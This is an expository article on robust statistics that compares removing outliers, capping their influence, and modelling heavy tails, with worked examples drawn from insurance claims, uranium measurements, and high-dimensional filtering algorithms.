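# Limiting the influence of each observation: adversarial contamination, heavy tails and the cost of discarding data

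## Outliers, estimators and two models of bad data

An outlier is an observation that lies far from the rest of its sample. Robust statistics studies methods that still give reasonable answers when data contain outliers or otherwise depart from the methods' assumptions. The field took its modern form in the 1960s, but scientists had already disagreed about how to treat outliers for more than a century. The astronomer Friedrich Bessel wrote in 1838 that he had never rejected an observation merely because it lay far from the others, as F. J. Anscombe recounts in *Rejection of Outliers* (1960). Machine learning has since renewed interest in the subject, because its datasets are often too large to check by hand and an attacker who slips a small share of fake records into one can badly degrade what a model learns from it.

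An estimator is a rule that turns a sample into a guess at some unknown quantity. The most familiar one is the sample mean, which adds up the observations and divides by their number, n. An observation's influence is how far the estimate moves when someone adds or changes that observation. If one value changes by some amount, the sample mean changes by that amount divided by n. A large sample therefore reduces the effect of an error of fixed size, but a large enough error can still move the mean by any amount.

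*Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, a page in the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists eight measurements on a uranium isotope that show the problem in a small sample. Seven lie between 199.31 and 202.18, and the eighth is 245.57. The mean of all eight is 206.43, higher than any of the other seven; without the eighth it is 200.84. If a misplaced decimal point had turned 245.57 into 2,455.7, the mean would have been 482.70. The median, the middle value of the sorted sample, is 201.37 with either value.

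Statisticians summarise this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest share of arbitrary observations that can move an estimate without limit. A single observation can do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n, which is close to zero in a large sample. The median's is about one half. No estimator that shifts with its data (adding 5 to every observation raises the estimate by 5) has a higher breakdown point than the median, according to the lecture notes *Short course on robust statistics* (2025).

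### Ninety-nine small claims and one large one

Suppose an insurer wants to know the average cost of a claim. In a large set of past claims, 99% cost 100 and 1% cost 20,000. The mean is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 20,000 = 299. If the insurer deletes the top 1% as outliers, the mean falls to 100.

If the large claims are typing errors and every claim really cost 100, deleting them gives exactly the right answer, and an insurer who kept them would charge about three times the right price. If they are real, a thousand future claims will cost about 299,000 in total, and an insurer who priced them at 100 each will have collected only 100,000. The 1% of records that looked suspicious would then account for two thirds of the money paid out. A real claim of 20,000 is an informative observation, meaning that it carries information about the quantity to be learned, however extreme it looks.

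The median claim is 100 whether or not the large claims are real, which is fine for the insurer if they are errors but useless if they are real. Anscombe made the same point about harvests and factory output, where people need to know the mean yield, which is a different quantity from the median.

Anscombe also distinguished outliers, which lie abnormally far from the other observations, from spurious observations, which are affected by a large error of measurement or execution. Execution errors include measuring the wrong thing or someone outside the population under study. An analyst who knew that an outlier was spurious, and could not correct it, would be justified in discarding and forgetting it. An analyst who knew that it came from the population's natural variability might still leave it out of a particular calculation, but ought to report it. Anscombe added that usually nobody can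 check directly, so whether a value is spurious remains "a matter of conjecture".

Industrial practice still follows this division. *Standard Practice for Dealing With Outlying Observations* (2021), from the standards body ASTM, tells experimenters to discard a result when they know that something went wrong in the procedure, whether or not the result agrees with the rest of the data. The reason for discarding it is then how the measurement was made, which a statistical test cannot show. Grubbs' test, which checks whether the most extreme value lies too far out for a sample from a normal distribution, gives the uranium reading of 245.57 a score of 2.47 against a threshold of 2.03. This is good evidence that the eight readings do not all come from one normal distribution, but it does not show whether the instrument failed or the quantity varies more than a normal distribution allows. NIST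 therefore advises against deleting an outlier without some reason to think it wrong.

The claims are a harder case, because the two explanations predict the same data. In one world, every claim costs 100, but a clerk enters 20,000 in one record out of a hundred, at random. In another, one claim in a hundred really does cost 20,000 and the rest cost 100. Samples from the two worlds look alike at every sample size, though the true means are 100 and 299. Any estimator gives the same answer in both, so it is off by at least 99.5 in at least one of them. The analyst cannot tell from the sample where its extreme values came from, and so has to assume an origin for them. Most of the theory rests on one of two such assumptions.

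### Contamination: some of the data are wrong

In a contamination model, most observations come from the distribution of interest, and the rest may take any value. The contamination rate, ε, is the fraction of the sample that may be corrupted in this way.

The older version goes back to the statistician Peter Huber in 1964. Under Huber contamination, each observation comes from the true distribution F with probability 1 − ε and from an unknown, arbitrary distribution H with probability ε, so the data follow (1 − ε)F + εH. The careless clerk is an example with ε = 1%, where F puts all its weight on 100 and H puts all its weight on 20,000. An opponent who chooses H must do so before seeing any data, and can only add bad observations, not remove good ones.

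Strong contamination drops both restrictions. An adversary sees the whole clean sample and then replaces any share ε of it with whatever values it likes. The removals matter as much as the additions. Suppose an insurer's file contains 1,000 genuine claims, ten of 20,000 and the rest of 100. An adversary with ε = 1% can overwrite the ten large claims with claims of 100. The insurer then sees 1,000 identical claims and no outliers, although the mean of the genuine claims is 299. De Juan and Mazuelas, in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025), attribute this adversary's extra power to its ability to inspect the values and choose which good observations to remove, whereas a weaker adversary removes them at random.

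Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, compared adversaries who see the sample with ones who have the same powers of corruption but must commit in advance. They proved that an analyst can neutralise the advantage of seeing the sample by collecting a polynomially larger one, which can be much larger in practice, and running the original method on a random part of it.

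Bad data can arise without malice in either version. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) lists errors in assembling the data and a slightly wrong model of the population alongside deliberate poisoning. Assuming an adversary covers all of these cases, because a guarantee that holds against the worst possible replacement also holds against an ordinary typing error. The bad observations need not look extreme, either. *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation* (2019) notes that the arbitrary part of Huber's mixture covers subtle deviations as well as gross ones, and an adversary who wants to escape notice will prefer subtle ones.

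The analyst does not know which observations are wrong or how they went wrong, but does have an assumption about the clean data (that they are Gaussian, say, or that their variance is finite) and usually a figure for ε. Without that assumption, estimation is hopeless. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, describe a family of distributions in which a single point, equal to the mean, has probability ε and every other point has probability zero. With clean data, the analyst can find the mean by waiting for a value to appear twice, but an adversary who removes the repeated values removes all the sample's information about the mean.

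Having to specify ε is more awkward, since few people know what share of their data is wrong. Kamath assumes ε is known for convenience and reports that this matters little in most problems, but some simple methods do need it. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico's *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) studies the estimator that deletes the k smallest and k largest values and averages the rest. For contaminated data, its guarantee requires choosing k based on ε and the desired confidence level. In every case ε must be below one half. Otherwise, two different means can generate the same corrupted data, as *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) notes. If half the claims in a file are for 100 and half are for 20,000, and half the file may be wrong, either half could be the true one.

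### Heavy tails: all of the data are right

In the heavy-tailed model, every observation is an independent draw from the distribution of interest, with no adversary and no errors. Outliers are values that the distribution itself occasionally produces. The analyst knows very little about the distribution's shape, and often assumes only that its variance is finite, so that it has a standard deviation σ, the usual measure of how widely values spread around their mean. Nothing further limits how large the rare values may be.

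The second world of the insurance example, in which the large claims are real, illustrates this. The standard deviation there is about 1,980, more than six times the mean, although 99 claims in 100 are identical. About 37% of samples of 100 claims contain no large claim, and each of those samples has a mean of 100. Each large claim in a sample adds 199 to the sample mean. About 8% of samples contain three or more large claims and overshoot the true mean by at least 398, and about one sample in 300 contains five or more and overshoots it by at least 796.

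Statements of this kind need a fourth symbol, δ, for the failure probability, which is the probability that a stated error bound does not hold. A guarantee with δ = 1% means that the estimate will lie within the stated distance of the truth for 99 samples out of 100, but it does not limit the error in the remaining one. Lugosi and Mendelson, in their survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019), prefer guarantees in this form to the average squared error, because an average can hide the fact that an estimator is usually close to the truth but occasionally far from it.

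### What an analysis has to prove

The two models pose different difficulties. Under adversarial contamination, the sample mean has no error guarantee, because an adversary who controls one record can move the mean anywhere. The adversary succeeds with certainty, so even a bound that holds only 90% of the time is impossible. *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (Cherapanamjeri and Lee, 2024) describes the difficulty as getting "any bound at all". An analysis has to show that the error has a finite bound whatever the adversary does, and that this bound is small when ε is small.

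More data cannot remove all of the error when the contamination rate is fixed, because the number of bad observations grows in step with the good ones. Diakonikolas and Kane show this for the most favourable case, Gaussian data under Huber contamination. Take two Gaussian distributions whose means differ by a small amount, of the order of ε. An opponent can add different noise to each so that the two mixtures are identical. Even an infinite sample could not then distinguish them, so some of the error is permanent. The minimum error is higher under weaker assumptions, because two distributions can then agree on all but a share ε of their probability and still have means far apart, as the two insurance worlds do. Where only the variance is finite, de Juan and Mazuelas estimate that extra data stop helping at about log(2/δ)/ε observations, up to constant factors. For ε and δ both at 1%, that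 is around 530.

With heavy tails, the error has no floor. The sample mean's typical error is σ/√n, which for the real insurance claims is about 198 with 100 claims, 63 with 1,000 and 20 with 10,000, and it keeps shrinking as the sample grows. But a rare bad sample can produce a much larger error. If the variance is known only to be finite, the best general error bound for the sample mean grows in proportion to 1/√δ, where δ is the allowed probability of exceeding the bound. Reducing δ from 1% to 0.01% therefore makes the bound ten times as wide, whereas for Gaussian data the same change widens it by only about half. Researchers studying heavy-tailed data therefore try to show that some other estimator's error grows nearly as slowly as in the Gaussian case. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that some growth is unavoidable, using a distribution shaped much like the insurance claims, with one common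 value and one rare large one. Sometimes the rare value doesn't appear in the sample, and no estimator can then determine what it would have been.

An analyst may well face both problems at once, when the same file contains real large claims and mistyped ones. *Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise* (2026) studies this case. In its setting, the clean data have finite variance, and the adversary knows how the data are generated and which estimation method the analyst will use.

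This literature takes three approaches to an extreme observation. The first removes it before estimating anything, on the assumption that it is probably wrong. The second keeps it but caps its influence, so that beyond some limit a more extreme value does not move the estimate further. The third treats it as a genuine draw from a heavy-tailed distribution, and therefore as part of what the analyst set out to measure.

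## The case for removing suspect observations

A gross error carries no information about the quantity an analyst wants to estimate, so giving it any weight can only make the estimate worse. If the 1% of insurance claims recorded at 20,000 are typing errors, an insurer who cuts each one to 500 instead of deleting it overestimates the average claim by 4. The hard part is finding the records to delete, and the oldest methods check one value at a time.

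### Rejection rules and masking

The classical rule turns each observation into a z-score, its distance from the sample mean divided by the sample standard deviation, and flags any score beyond a limit such as 2.5. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives an example where this rule fails. Five measurements of a length range from 6.25 to 6.34, but the fourth, 6.31, is recorded as 63.1. The error raises the mean from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. The rule misses the wrong value because its z-score is only 1.79, not much above the 1.41 that the largest measurement had before the error.

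No value in a sample of n can score above (n − 1)/√n, however wrong it is. For five observations the limit is 1.79, and a sample needs at least nine before any value can reach 2.5. The uranium reading of 245.57 scored 2.47, almost the maximum for eight readings, so a cutoff of 2.5 would not have flagged it. Grubbs' test does flag it, because the test's threshold depends on the sample size.

Several errors are harder to detect than one because together they inflate the measured spread and so hide one another, an effect called masking. Among 20 observations, a single error can score as much as 4.25. Two equal errors can score at most 2.92 each and three at most 2.32, so a rule with a limit of 2.5 misses all three. *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (2016) gives a general formula for this maximum. The opposite mistake is swamping, in which outliers distort the fit so much that good observations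 look suspicious.

The usual remedy is to measure distance from the median, in units of a spread that a few errors cannot inflate. Rousseeuw and Hubert use the median absolute deviation, which is the observations' median distance from their own median, multiplied by 1.4826 to match the standard deviation for Gaussian data. It is 0.044 with or without the error, and 63.1 now lies 1,277.5 of these units from the median. According to *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024), Anthony Atkinson proposed a similar approach for regression in 1986, fitting the data by a method that resists outliers and then examining the points that this fit exposes.

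Trimming avoids masking because it doesn't test for outliers. It discards values by rank alone, so the largest value is removed whether it is 63.1 or 6,310. In one dimension, the trimmed mean achieves the best possible order of error, so an analyst with a single column of numbers has little need for a more complex method.

### Outliers at an ordinary distance

Most datasets record many values for each observation. Suppose that each observation has d = 1,000 values, or coordinates, and that an adversary controls a fraction ε = 0.1 of the observations. The genuine data are Gaussian, with independent coordinates that each have variance 1. A genuine observation typically lies about √1,000, or 31.6, from the true mean, because its 1,000 squared deviations average about 1. If the adversary puts every outlier one unit above the true mean in each coordinate, the outliers also lie 31.6 from the mean,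 and none of their coordinates is unusual. Yet they raise the sample mean by 0.1 in every coordinate, which moves it by 0.1 × 31.6 ≈ 3.2 overall.

Replacing the mean with the median of each coordinate makes this worse. All the bad values lie above the median, so the lower half of the sample comes entirely from the good 90%. The median therefore sits at the good data's 55.6th percentile, which is 0.14 too high. Over 1,000 coordinates the errors combine to 0.14 × 31.6 = 4.4, compared with 0.44 for ten coordinates. The error grows in proportion to ε√d, and Lai, Rao and Vempala proved in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (2016) that for Gaussian data it grows no faster.

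Other simple methods fail in the same way. Diakonikolas and Kane give the same ε√d error for the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the observations. Dalalyan and Minasyan, in *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean*, consider deleting every point more than 2√d from the centre and averaging the rest. Outliers at distance √d are all kept, and although each has little effect alone, they lie in the same direction and together produce an error of order ε√d.

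The Tukey median does better because it is chosen to be central along every direction, not only along the coordinate axes. For Gaussian data, its error from contamination is of order ε in any dimension. But computing it is NP-hard, which makes it impractical beyond a few dimensions. Kamath describes a dilemma that lasted until 2016, in which every method either took time exponential in d or had an error that grew with d.

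### The filter

In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues avoided the dilemma with an algorithm they called a filter. It relies on the fact that outliers cannot move the mean far in some direction without also increasing the spread of the data in that direction. If a share ε of the sample moves the mean by Δ, those observations must lie, on average, Δ/ε from the true mean along that direction. They then add at least ε(Δ/ε)² = Δ²/ε to the average squared distance. In the example, a shift of 3.2 requires outliers 31.6 away and adds 100 to an average squared distance that would otherwise be 1. Outliers scattered in random directions would increase the spread in any one direction much less, but their effects on the mean would largely cancel. An analyst can therefore leave those in and look only for groups of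 outliers that shift the mean in the same direction.

The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Compute the sample's mean and its covariance matrix, a d × d table that gives the variance along any direction.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance, which is the matrix's leading eigenvector.
3. If that variance is close to what clean data would give, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, score each observation by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
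5. Remove the observations with the highest scores, or reduce their weights, and go back to step 1.

In the example, the variance is largest along the diagonal, where all coordinates increase together. It is about 91 there instead of 1. Outliers score about 810 and genuine observations about 11 on average, so the highest-scoring tenth of observations are all outliers, and the filter can remove them in one pass.

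A more careful adversary would put the outliers only 0.1 above the mean in each coordinate. This moves the mean by 0.32 and raises the variance along the diagonal to 1.8, an increase that is still detectable in a large sample. But about one genuine observation in 150 now scores at least as high as the outliers, so any threshold low enough to remove the outliers also removes those genuine observations.

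The filter's threshold depends on what the analyst knows about the clean data. For Gaussian data, Kamath's version finds a distance beyond which there are many more observations than a Gaussian distribution would produce, and deletes all of them. If the analyst knows only that the variance is bounded, there is no such benchmark, so Diakonikolas and Kane make only the top-scoring share ε eligible for removal. They then draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score and delete every eligible observation above it. An eligible observation with twice the score of another is twice as likely to be deleted. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) uses the same cutoff, a decade after the first filter.

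The case for the filter rests on two guarantees, which *Robust Generalized Method of Moments* (2021) states as separate lemmas. The first is that the bad observations cannot have moved the mean far if the filter finds nothing to remove. The second is that when the filter does remove observations, it removes on average at least as many bad ones as good ones.

### Why a small spread is enough

Both guarantees depend on the good observations forming a stable set: a large subset of the data whose mean is near the true mean and whose spread is bounded in every direction, even after further deletions. Write μ for the true mean, and rescale the data so that the true variance is 1 in every direction. For a vector v of length one, v·(x − μ) is how far the observation x lies from μ along v. A set S is stable at contamination rate ε, with radius r (at least ε), if the following hold for every direction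 v and every subset S′ that contains at least a share 1 − ε of S:

- the average of v·(x − μ) over S′ is between −r and r;
- the average of (v·(x − μ))² over S′ is within r²/ε of 1.

The words "every subset" matter most because an adversary can choose which good observations to delete. With Gaussian data and ε = 0.1, the most damaging choice along a given direction is to delete the lowest tenth of the values, which raises the mean by about 0.2, so r must be at least that large. In general, r is of order ε√log(1/ε) for Gaussian data. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that a sample of order d/ε² observations is stable at that radius with high probability, which means some multiple of 100,000 in the example. If the analyst knows only that the variance is bounded, a few genuine values may be extreme enough to make the whole sample unstable. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*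 (2022) states that a large subset of the sample is still stable in that case, with a radius of order √ε.

Now suppose that a share ε of the sample is bad and that no direction has variance above 1 + λ. Let D be the distance between the mean of the surviving good observations and the mean of the bad ones. Along the line that joins those two means, the variance of the whole sample splits into three parts:

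total variance = (1 − ε) × variance of the good + ε × variance of the bad + ε(1 − ε)D².

The total variance is at most 1 + λ. Stability keeps the variance of the good observations close to 1, and the variance of the bad ones cannot be negative. The last term must therefore be small, so D is at most of order r/ε + √(λ/ε). The bad observations are a share ε of the sample, so they move its mean a distance εD from the good observations' mean, which is itself within r of the truth. The total error is of order r + √(ελ), and d does not appear in it.

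For a rough figure, suppose a very large Gaussian sample has ε = 0.1 and variance of at most 1.5 in every direction. An adversary who deleted the most extreme tenth of the good observations along one direction could lower their variance in that direction to 0.62. The last term is then at most 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.62 = 0.94, so D is at most 3.2. The sample mean is therefore within 0.32 of the good observations' mean whether d is 10 or 1,000. That puts it within about 0.5 of the truth, whereas the coordinate-wise median was off by 4.4.

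### How many good observations the filter removes

The second guarantee compares the scores of good and bad observations. Scores along the chosen direction average 1 + λ, but the good observations' scores average only slightly more than 1, so most of the excess λ must come from the bad ones. Because good observations greatly outnumber bad ones, their ordinary scores could still add up to a larger total. For this reason, only the fraction ε of observations with the highest scores is eligible for removal.

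Stability limits how much good observations contribute to that top share. Their average squared distance must stay near 1 whether or not the highest-scoring good observations are included, so those observations cannot contribute much. Diakonikolas and Kane show that once λ exceeds 8r²/ε, good observations account for at most half of the total score in the top share. Since the chance of removal is proportional to the score, each round removes on average at least as many bad observations as good ones.

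That settles one round, but bad luck over many rounds could still remove too many good observations. To limit this risk, count the good observations that are missing plus the bad ones that are present. After the adversary's replacements, this count starts at 2εn. Removing a bad observation lowers it by one and removing a good one raises it by one, so on average it never rises, and it cannot fall below zero. The chance that such a count ever exceeds three times its starting value is at most 1/3. Therefore, with probability at least 2/3, no more than 6εn good observations are ever missing.

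This bound is loose. At ε = 1% it allows the loss of 6% of the good data, which is tolerable, but at ε = 10% it allows 60%, and the theorem requires ε to be small. Reducing weights in proportion to the scores, instead of deleting observations at random, makes the argument deterministic. The good weight lost then never exceeds the bad weight removed, which is at most ε. This method is slower, because each round may reduce only one observation's weight to zero.

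### Weights between zero and a full share

Diakonikolas and colleagues' 2016 paper also contains a method that uses only weights. The weights are zero or more, add up to 1, and cannot exceed 1/((1 − ε)n) each. With 1,000 observations and ε = 0.1, the limit is 1/900, slightly above the equal share of 1/1,000. The analyst can therefore remove 100 observations entirely, or reduce the weight of a larger number, but cannot base the estimate on only a few. The method looks for permitted weights that leave the weighted data without large variance in any direction. The argument about stable sets then applies to the weighted mean as well.

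Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, describe every permitted weighting as a mixture of trimmings, each of which deletes the same number of observations and weights the rest equally. An observation that half of the mixture deletes gets half the maximum weight. Along a single direction, the weights that minimise the average squared distance from a fixed centre simply delete the most distant observations. Partial weights become useful when no single deletion suits every direction.

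The best weights are hard to find because the variance depends on the weighted mean, which changes with the weights. Dalalyan and Minasyan's iteratively reweighted mean alternates between the two. It starts with the geometric median as the centre, finds the permitted weights that minimise the largest excess variance around it, takes the weighted mean as the new centre, and repeats. Each round multiplies the error left over from the starting point by at most √(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.375 for ε = 0.1. Their formula gives seven rounds when d = 1,000. The factor is below 1 only when ε is under about 0.28, and above that the method uses the geometric median instead. The analyst must supply ε and the clean data's covariance matrix.

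Oliveira and colleagues analyse four newer reweighting methods that need only one leading direction per round and do not require knowing how heavy the clean data's tails are. The guarantees hold as long as the share of weight removed stays below one third. Beyond that, a method can settle on weights arbitrarily far from the best, according to earlier work by Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt that Oliveira and colleagues cite.

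### The good observations that go too

Filters work well in simulations. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, corrupted 10% of Gaussian samples ranging from 100,000 observations in 100 dimensions to 400,000 in 400 dimensions. The filter's error was almost identical to that of the mean of the uncorrupted observations, while the errors of the ordinary mean, distance-based pruning and the geometric median grew with the dimension. A naive implementation often removed no outliers because its thresholds were too conservative. The researchers therefore added a search that adjusts the threshold until the filter discards between half and one and a half times the assumed ε, so the amount discarded depends on the analyst's guess of ε.

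The same paper also supplies the best evidence against removal. The researchers took genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans, in which the two leading directions of variation reproduce a rough map of Europe, and added fake records that destroyed the map. The filter restored most of it but also deleted the records of real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset came from Turkey, and the researchers thought it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers among Western Europeans. Anyone studying the whole of Europe would have lost informative observations that nothing else in the sample could replace. Rousseeuw and Hubert describe a similar case, in which a robust fit to the brain and body weights of 28 animal species singles out three dinosaurs. They advise investigating such points rather than simply deleting them.

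Defenders of removal can reply that, under contamination, this loss is at most of the same order as an error the analyst cannot avoid. A strong adversary can already delete any share ε of the good data, and stability limits the damage from that deletion to r. If the filter deletes a further share of the same order, the damage stays of the same order. When only a variance of σ² is known, r is of order σ√ε, and Diakonikolas and Kane show that no method can guarantee a smaller error. For Gaussian data, the filter's error of ε√log(1/ε) exceeds the theoretical minimum of ε, but only by a factor of about 1.5 at ε = 10% and 2.1 at ε = 1%. Diakonikolas and Kane also cite evidence that no fast algorithm can close this gap against a strong adversary. Borrowing an estimator designed for heavy tails does not avoid the need to deal with outliers, since Cherapanamjeri and Lee proved that any general method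 of adapting one must first remove most of them or make them harmless.

The reply assumes that a share ε of the data may be wrong. In the insurance file, with ε = 1% and a standard deviation of 1,980, σ√ε is 198. Deleting the large claims when they are real lowers the estimate by 199, which is of the same order as the error that is unavoidable in theory under that assumption. But if every record is correct, the insurer could have avoided this error by keeping the claims.

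## The case for keeping every observation and capping its influence

Capping an observation's influence avoids the all-or-nothing decision of whether to delete it. The cap limits the damage from a wrong value while still letting a genuine one contribute to the estimate.

### Ten numbers

The sample 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 60 has a mean of 15, which is higher than nine of its ten values. Its median is 10, and deleting the 60 lowers the mean to 10 as well.

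The mean is the point where the residuals, the differences between the observations and the estimate, add up to zero. Each observation pulls the estimate towards itself in proportion to its residual, so the 60 pulls much harder than any other value. Huber's estimator limits that pull by capping the size of each residual at τ and finding the point where the capped residuals add up to zero. With τ = 2, that point is 10.25. The residual of the 60 is then 49.75 but counts as 2, the residual of the 8 is −2.25 but counts as −2, and the other eight residuals count in full and add up to zero. Without the 60, the capped estimate would be 10, so the 60 moves it by only 0.25.

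As the last value rises gradually from 12 to 60, the capped estimate starts at 10.22 and reaches 10.25 when the value is 12.25. It then stays at 10.25 however large the value becomes. Another rule deletes anything more than 2.5 scaled median absolute deviations from the median and averages the rest. Its estimate climbs to 10.37 as the last value approaches 13.71, then drops to 10 when the value crosses that threshold. A rounding difference in one measurement can therefore change this rule's result by more than the capped estimate changes over the whole rise from 12 to 60. The classical z-score rule with a limit of 2.5 has a larger jump, from 10.67 to 10, when the last value passes 16.7.

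Three equivalent descriptions of Huber's estimator appear in the literature. For a residual r:

- the pull is ψ(r) = r if |r| ≤ τ, and τ with the sign of r otherwise;
- the loss, whose total the estimate minimises, is r²/2 if |r| ≤ τ, and τ|r| − τ²/2 otherwise;
- the weight in a weighted mean is ψ(r)/r = min(1, τ/|r|).

The loss, whose slope is ψ, is quadratic near zero, as in least squares, and linear beyond the cap. Raising τ far enough turns the estimator into the mean, and lowering it towards zero turns it into the median, on which every observation has an equally large influence. An estimator that minimises a total loss of this kind is called an M-estimator.

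A filter is meant to reduce the weight of a bad observation to zero, while capping only lowers it. At the solution, the 60 has a weight of 2/49.75, or 4%, and the 8 has a weight of 89%. Under Huber's rule, the weight of an observation beyond the cap is inversely proportional to its distance from the estimate, so it pulls on the estimate with the same force however far away it is.

The weights also give a simple algorithm that starts from the median, computes each observation's weight, takes the weighted mean, and repeats the last two steps from the new estimate. For the ten numbers, the successive estimates are 10, 10.221, 10.247 and 10.250. Mathieu (2021), in *Concentration study of M-estimators using the influence function*, proves that with high probability each round removes at least a third of the remaining distance to the solution, if the cap is high enough and at most one observation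 in eight is bad.

### Huber's minimax argument

Many functions besides Huber's would limit the influence of a distant value. Huber derived his in 1964 by treating estimation as a game. The analyst chooses an estimator for normal data under Huber contamination. An opponent then chooses the contaminating distribution to make the estimator's variance as large as possible. The analyst wants the estimator whose worst-case variance is smallest.

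For symmetric data, the variance of an M-estimator in a large sample is about V/n, where

V = E[ψ(r)²] / (E[ψ′(r)])².

The numerator is the average squared pull, which is the source of the noise. The denominator depends on the average slope of ψ, which measures how much the total pull changes as the estimate moves off centre. The estimate is therefore less noisy when ψ is steep where most of the data lie and small where the bad data lie.

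The mean's ψ has a slope of 1 everywhere but grows without limit, so the opponent can make V arbitrarily large by placing bad values far enough away. The median's ψ is bounded, but only observations very close to the centre give the median information about where the centre is. If the clean data have variance 1 and ε is 10%, the worst-case V is infinite for the mean, 1.94 for the median and 1.49 for Huber's estimator with the best cap.

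To show why no other ψ does better, *Short course on robust statistics* constructs the opponent's most damaging distribution, which has a normal shape within τ of the centre and exponentially decaying tails beyond it. If the analyst knew that the data came from this distribution, the most efficient method would be maximum likelihood, which picks the centre that makes the observed sample most probable. Its ψ is the negative slope of the log-density, which equals r in the normal part and is constant in each exponential tail, exactly as in Huber's ψ. The opponent cannot improve on this distribution either, because under Huber's ψ any bad value beyond the cap contributes τ² to the average squared pull and nothing to the slope, however far out it lies.

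The worst distribution has much lighter tails than Huber had expected, because very distant values are easy to discount. An opponent does more damage with values that a sensible estimator still has to give weight to. The best cap falls as the contamination fraction ε rises, from 1.95 standard deviations at 1% to 1.14 at 10%.

### The price on clean data

Capping residuals loses some precision when the data are clean. Statisticians measure this loss by efficiency, the variance of the best estimator divided by the variance of the one in use. On clean Gaussian data, the best estimator is the mean, with V = 1. The formula for V gives the median an efficiency of 2/π, or 64%, so the median needs 157 observations to match the precision of the mean with 100.

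*Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (2024) illustrates Huber's estimator at its usual setting, a cap of 1.345 standard deviations. About 18% of clean Gaussian observations lie beyond that cap, yet the efficiency is 95%, so the estimator needs about 105 observations to match the precision of the mean with 100. The loss is small because the capped observations keep most of their influence. An observation two standard deviations out still has two thirds of the influence it would have without the cap. In practice the analyst must also estimate the standard deviation, using a method that outliers cannot inflate. For the ten numbers, the scaled median absolute deviation is 1.48, and 1.345 times this is 1.99, so the cap of 2 was close to the usual setting.

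### The influence function

Huber's game starts with an assumed ε. Frank Hampel, in a 1968 doctoral thesis, began with a single bad observation and asked how fast the estimate moves as that observation's share of the data grows from zero. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) describes the result as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Formally, let T(F) be the estimate for data with distribution F, and mix in a share t of observations that all equal x. The influence function is

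IF(x) = limit, as t → 0, of [T((1 − t)F + t·(point mass at x)) − T(F)] / t.

For an M-estimator, this equals ψ(x − T) divided by the expected slope of ψ. Huber's ψ has slope 1 inside the cap and 0 outside, so its expected slope is the share of the data inside the cap. In the ten-number sample, that share is 0.8 and ψ is 2 for the observation 60. Dividing 2 by 0.8 gives 2.5. The 60 is one of ten observations, so the formula gives a shift of 0.25, the same as found earlier.

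The largest value of the influence function measures how far a small share of bad data can shift an estimate. For Gaussian data with standard deviation 1, it is infinite for the mean, 1.25 for the median and 1.64 for Huber's estimator at the usual setting. If 1% of the data are bad, they can move the Huber estimate by about 0.016 standard deviations at most. Hampel also showed that, among estimators whose largest influence stays below a given limit, Huber's is the most precise on clean Gaussian data, with a different cap for each limit. Two quite different definitions of robustness thus lead to Huber's estimator, which is a better argument for it than either theorem alone.

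A derivative describes small amounts of contamination, so Hampel paired it with the breakdown point, which describes large ones. Any M-estimator with a bounded, nondecreasing ψ has a breakdown point of one half, the same as the median. Suppose an adversary replaces four of the ten numbers with enormous ones and the cap is 2. The four pull the estimate upwards with a total force of 8, and the other six can pull back with up to 12, so the estimate settles no more than 2 above the largest of the six. With five enormous values, the other five can at most match their pull, and the adversary can push the estimate as far as it likes. The bound applies to errors in the measured outcome, but in regression an extreme input can still have unlimited influence after the analyst has capped the residuals.

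### Letting the pull return to zero

The 60 in the example is almost certainly a mistake, but Huber's estimator still gives it as much influence as any value can have. Redescending estimators use a ψ that rises near the centre, as Huber's does, but then falls back towards zero, so a sufficiently distant observation has little or no effect. The best known is Tukey's biweight, which gives a residual r the weight (1 − (r/c)²)² if |r| is below c, and zero otherwise. The usual c is 4.685 standard deviations, which again gives 95% efficiency on clean Gaussian data.

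For the ten numbers, c is about 6.95. As the last value increases from 12, the biweight estimate rises to a peak of about 10.26 when that value is near 13.4, then falls back to 10 once the value passes 17. When the last value is 60, the estimate is the same as if the analyst had deleted the 60, but it never jumps as the last value increases.

This compromise helps most when the tails are very heavy. The Cauchy distribution is an extreme case, with tails so heavy that it has no mean. Maximum likelihood for Cauchy errors is itself a redescending method. In *Optimal convex M-estimation via score matching*, Feng, Kao and colleagues (2024) considered only convex losses, which have no false minima and whose ψ never turns back. For regression with Cauchy errors, they found that the best such loss resembles Huber's and reaches more than 87% of the efficiency of maximum likelihood. Even in this very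 favourable case, a redescending ψ therefore reduces the data needed by at most about 13%.

However, the biweight's equation can have more than one solution. If the estimate is 60, the observation at 60 has a residual of zero and every other observation has a weight of zero. No observation pulls on the estimate, so 60 solves the equation, just as 10 does. An estimate of 35 is also a solution, because every observation is too far away to pull on it. An algorithm that starts in the wrong place can stop at 35 or 60. *Weak Moment Methods for Statistical Inference* (2026) recommends starting the search from a robust estimate such as the median, or widening the range over which observations count.

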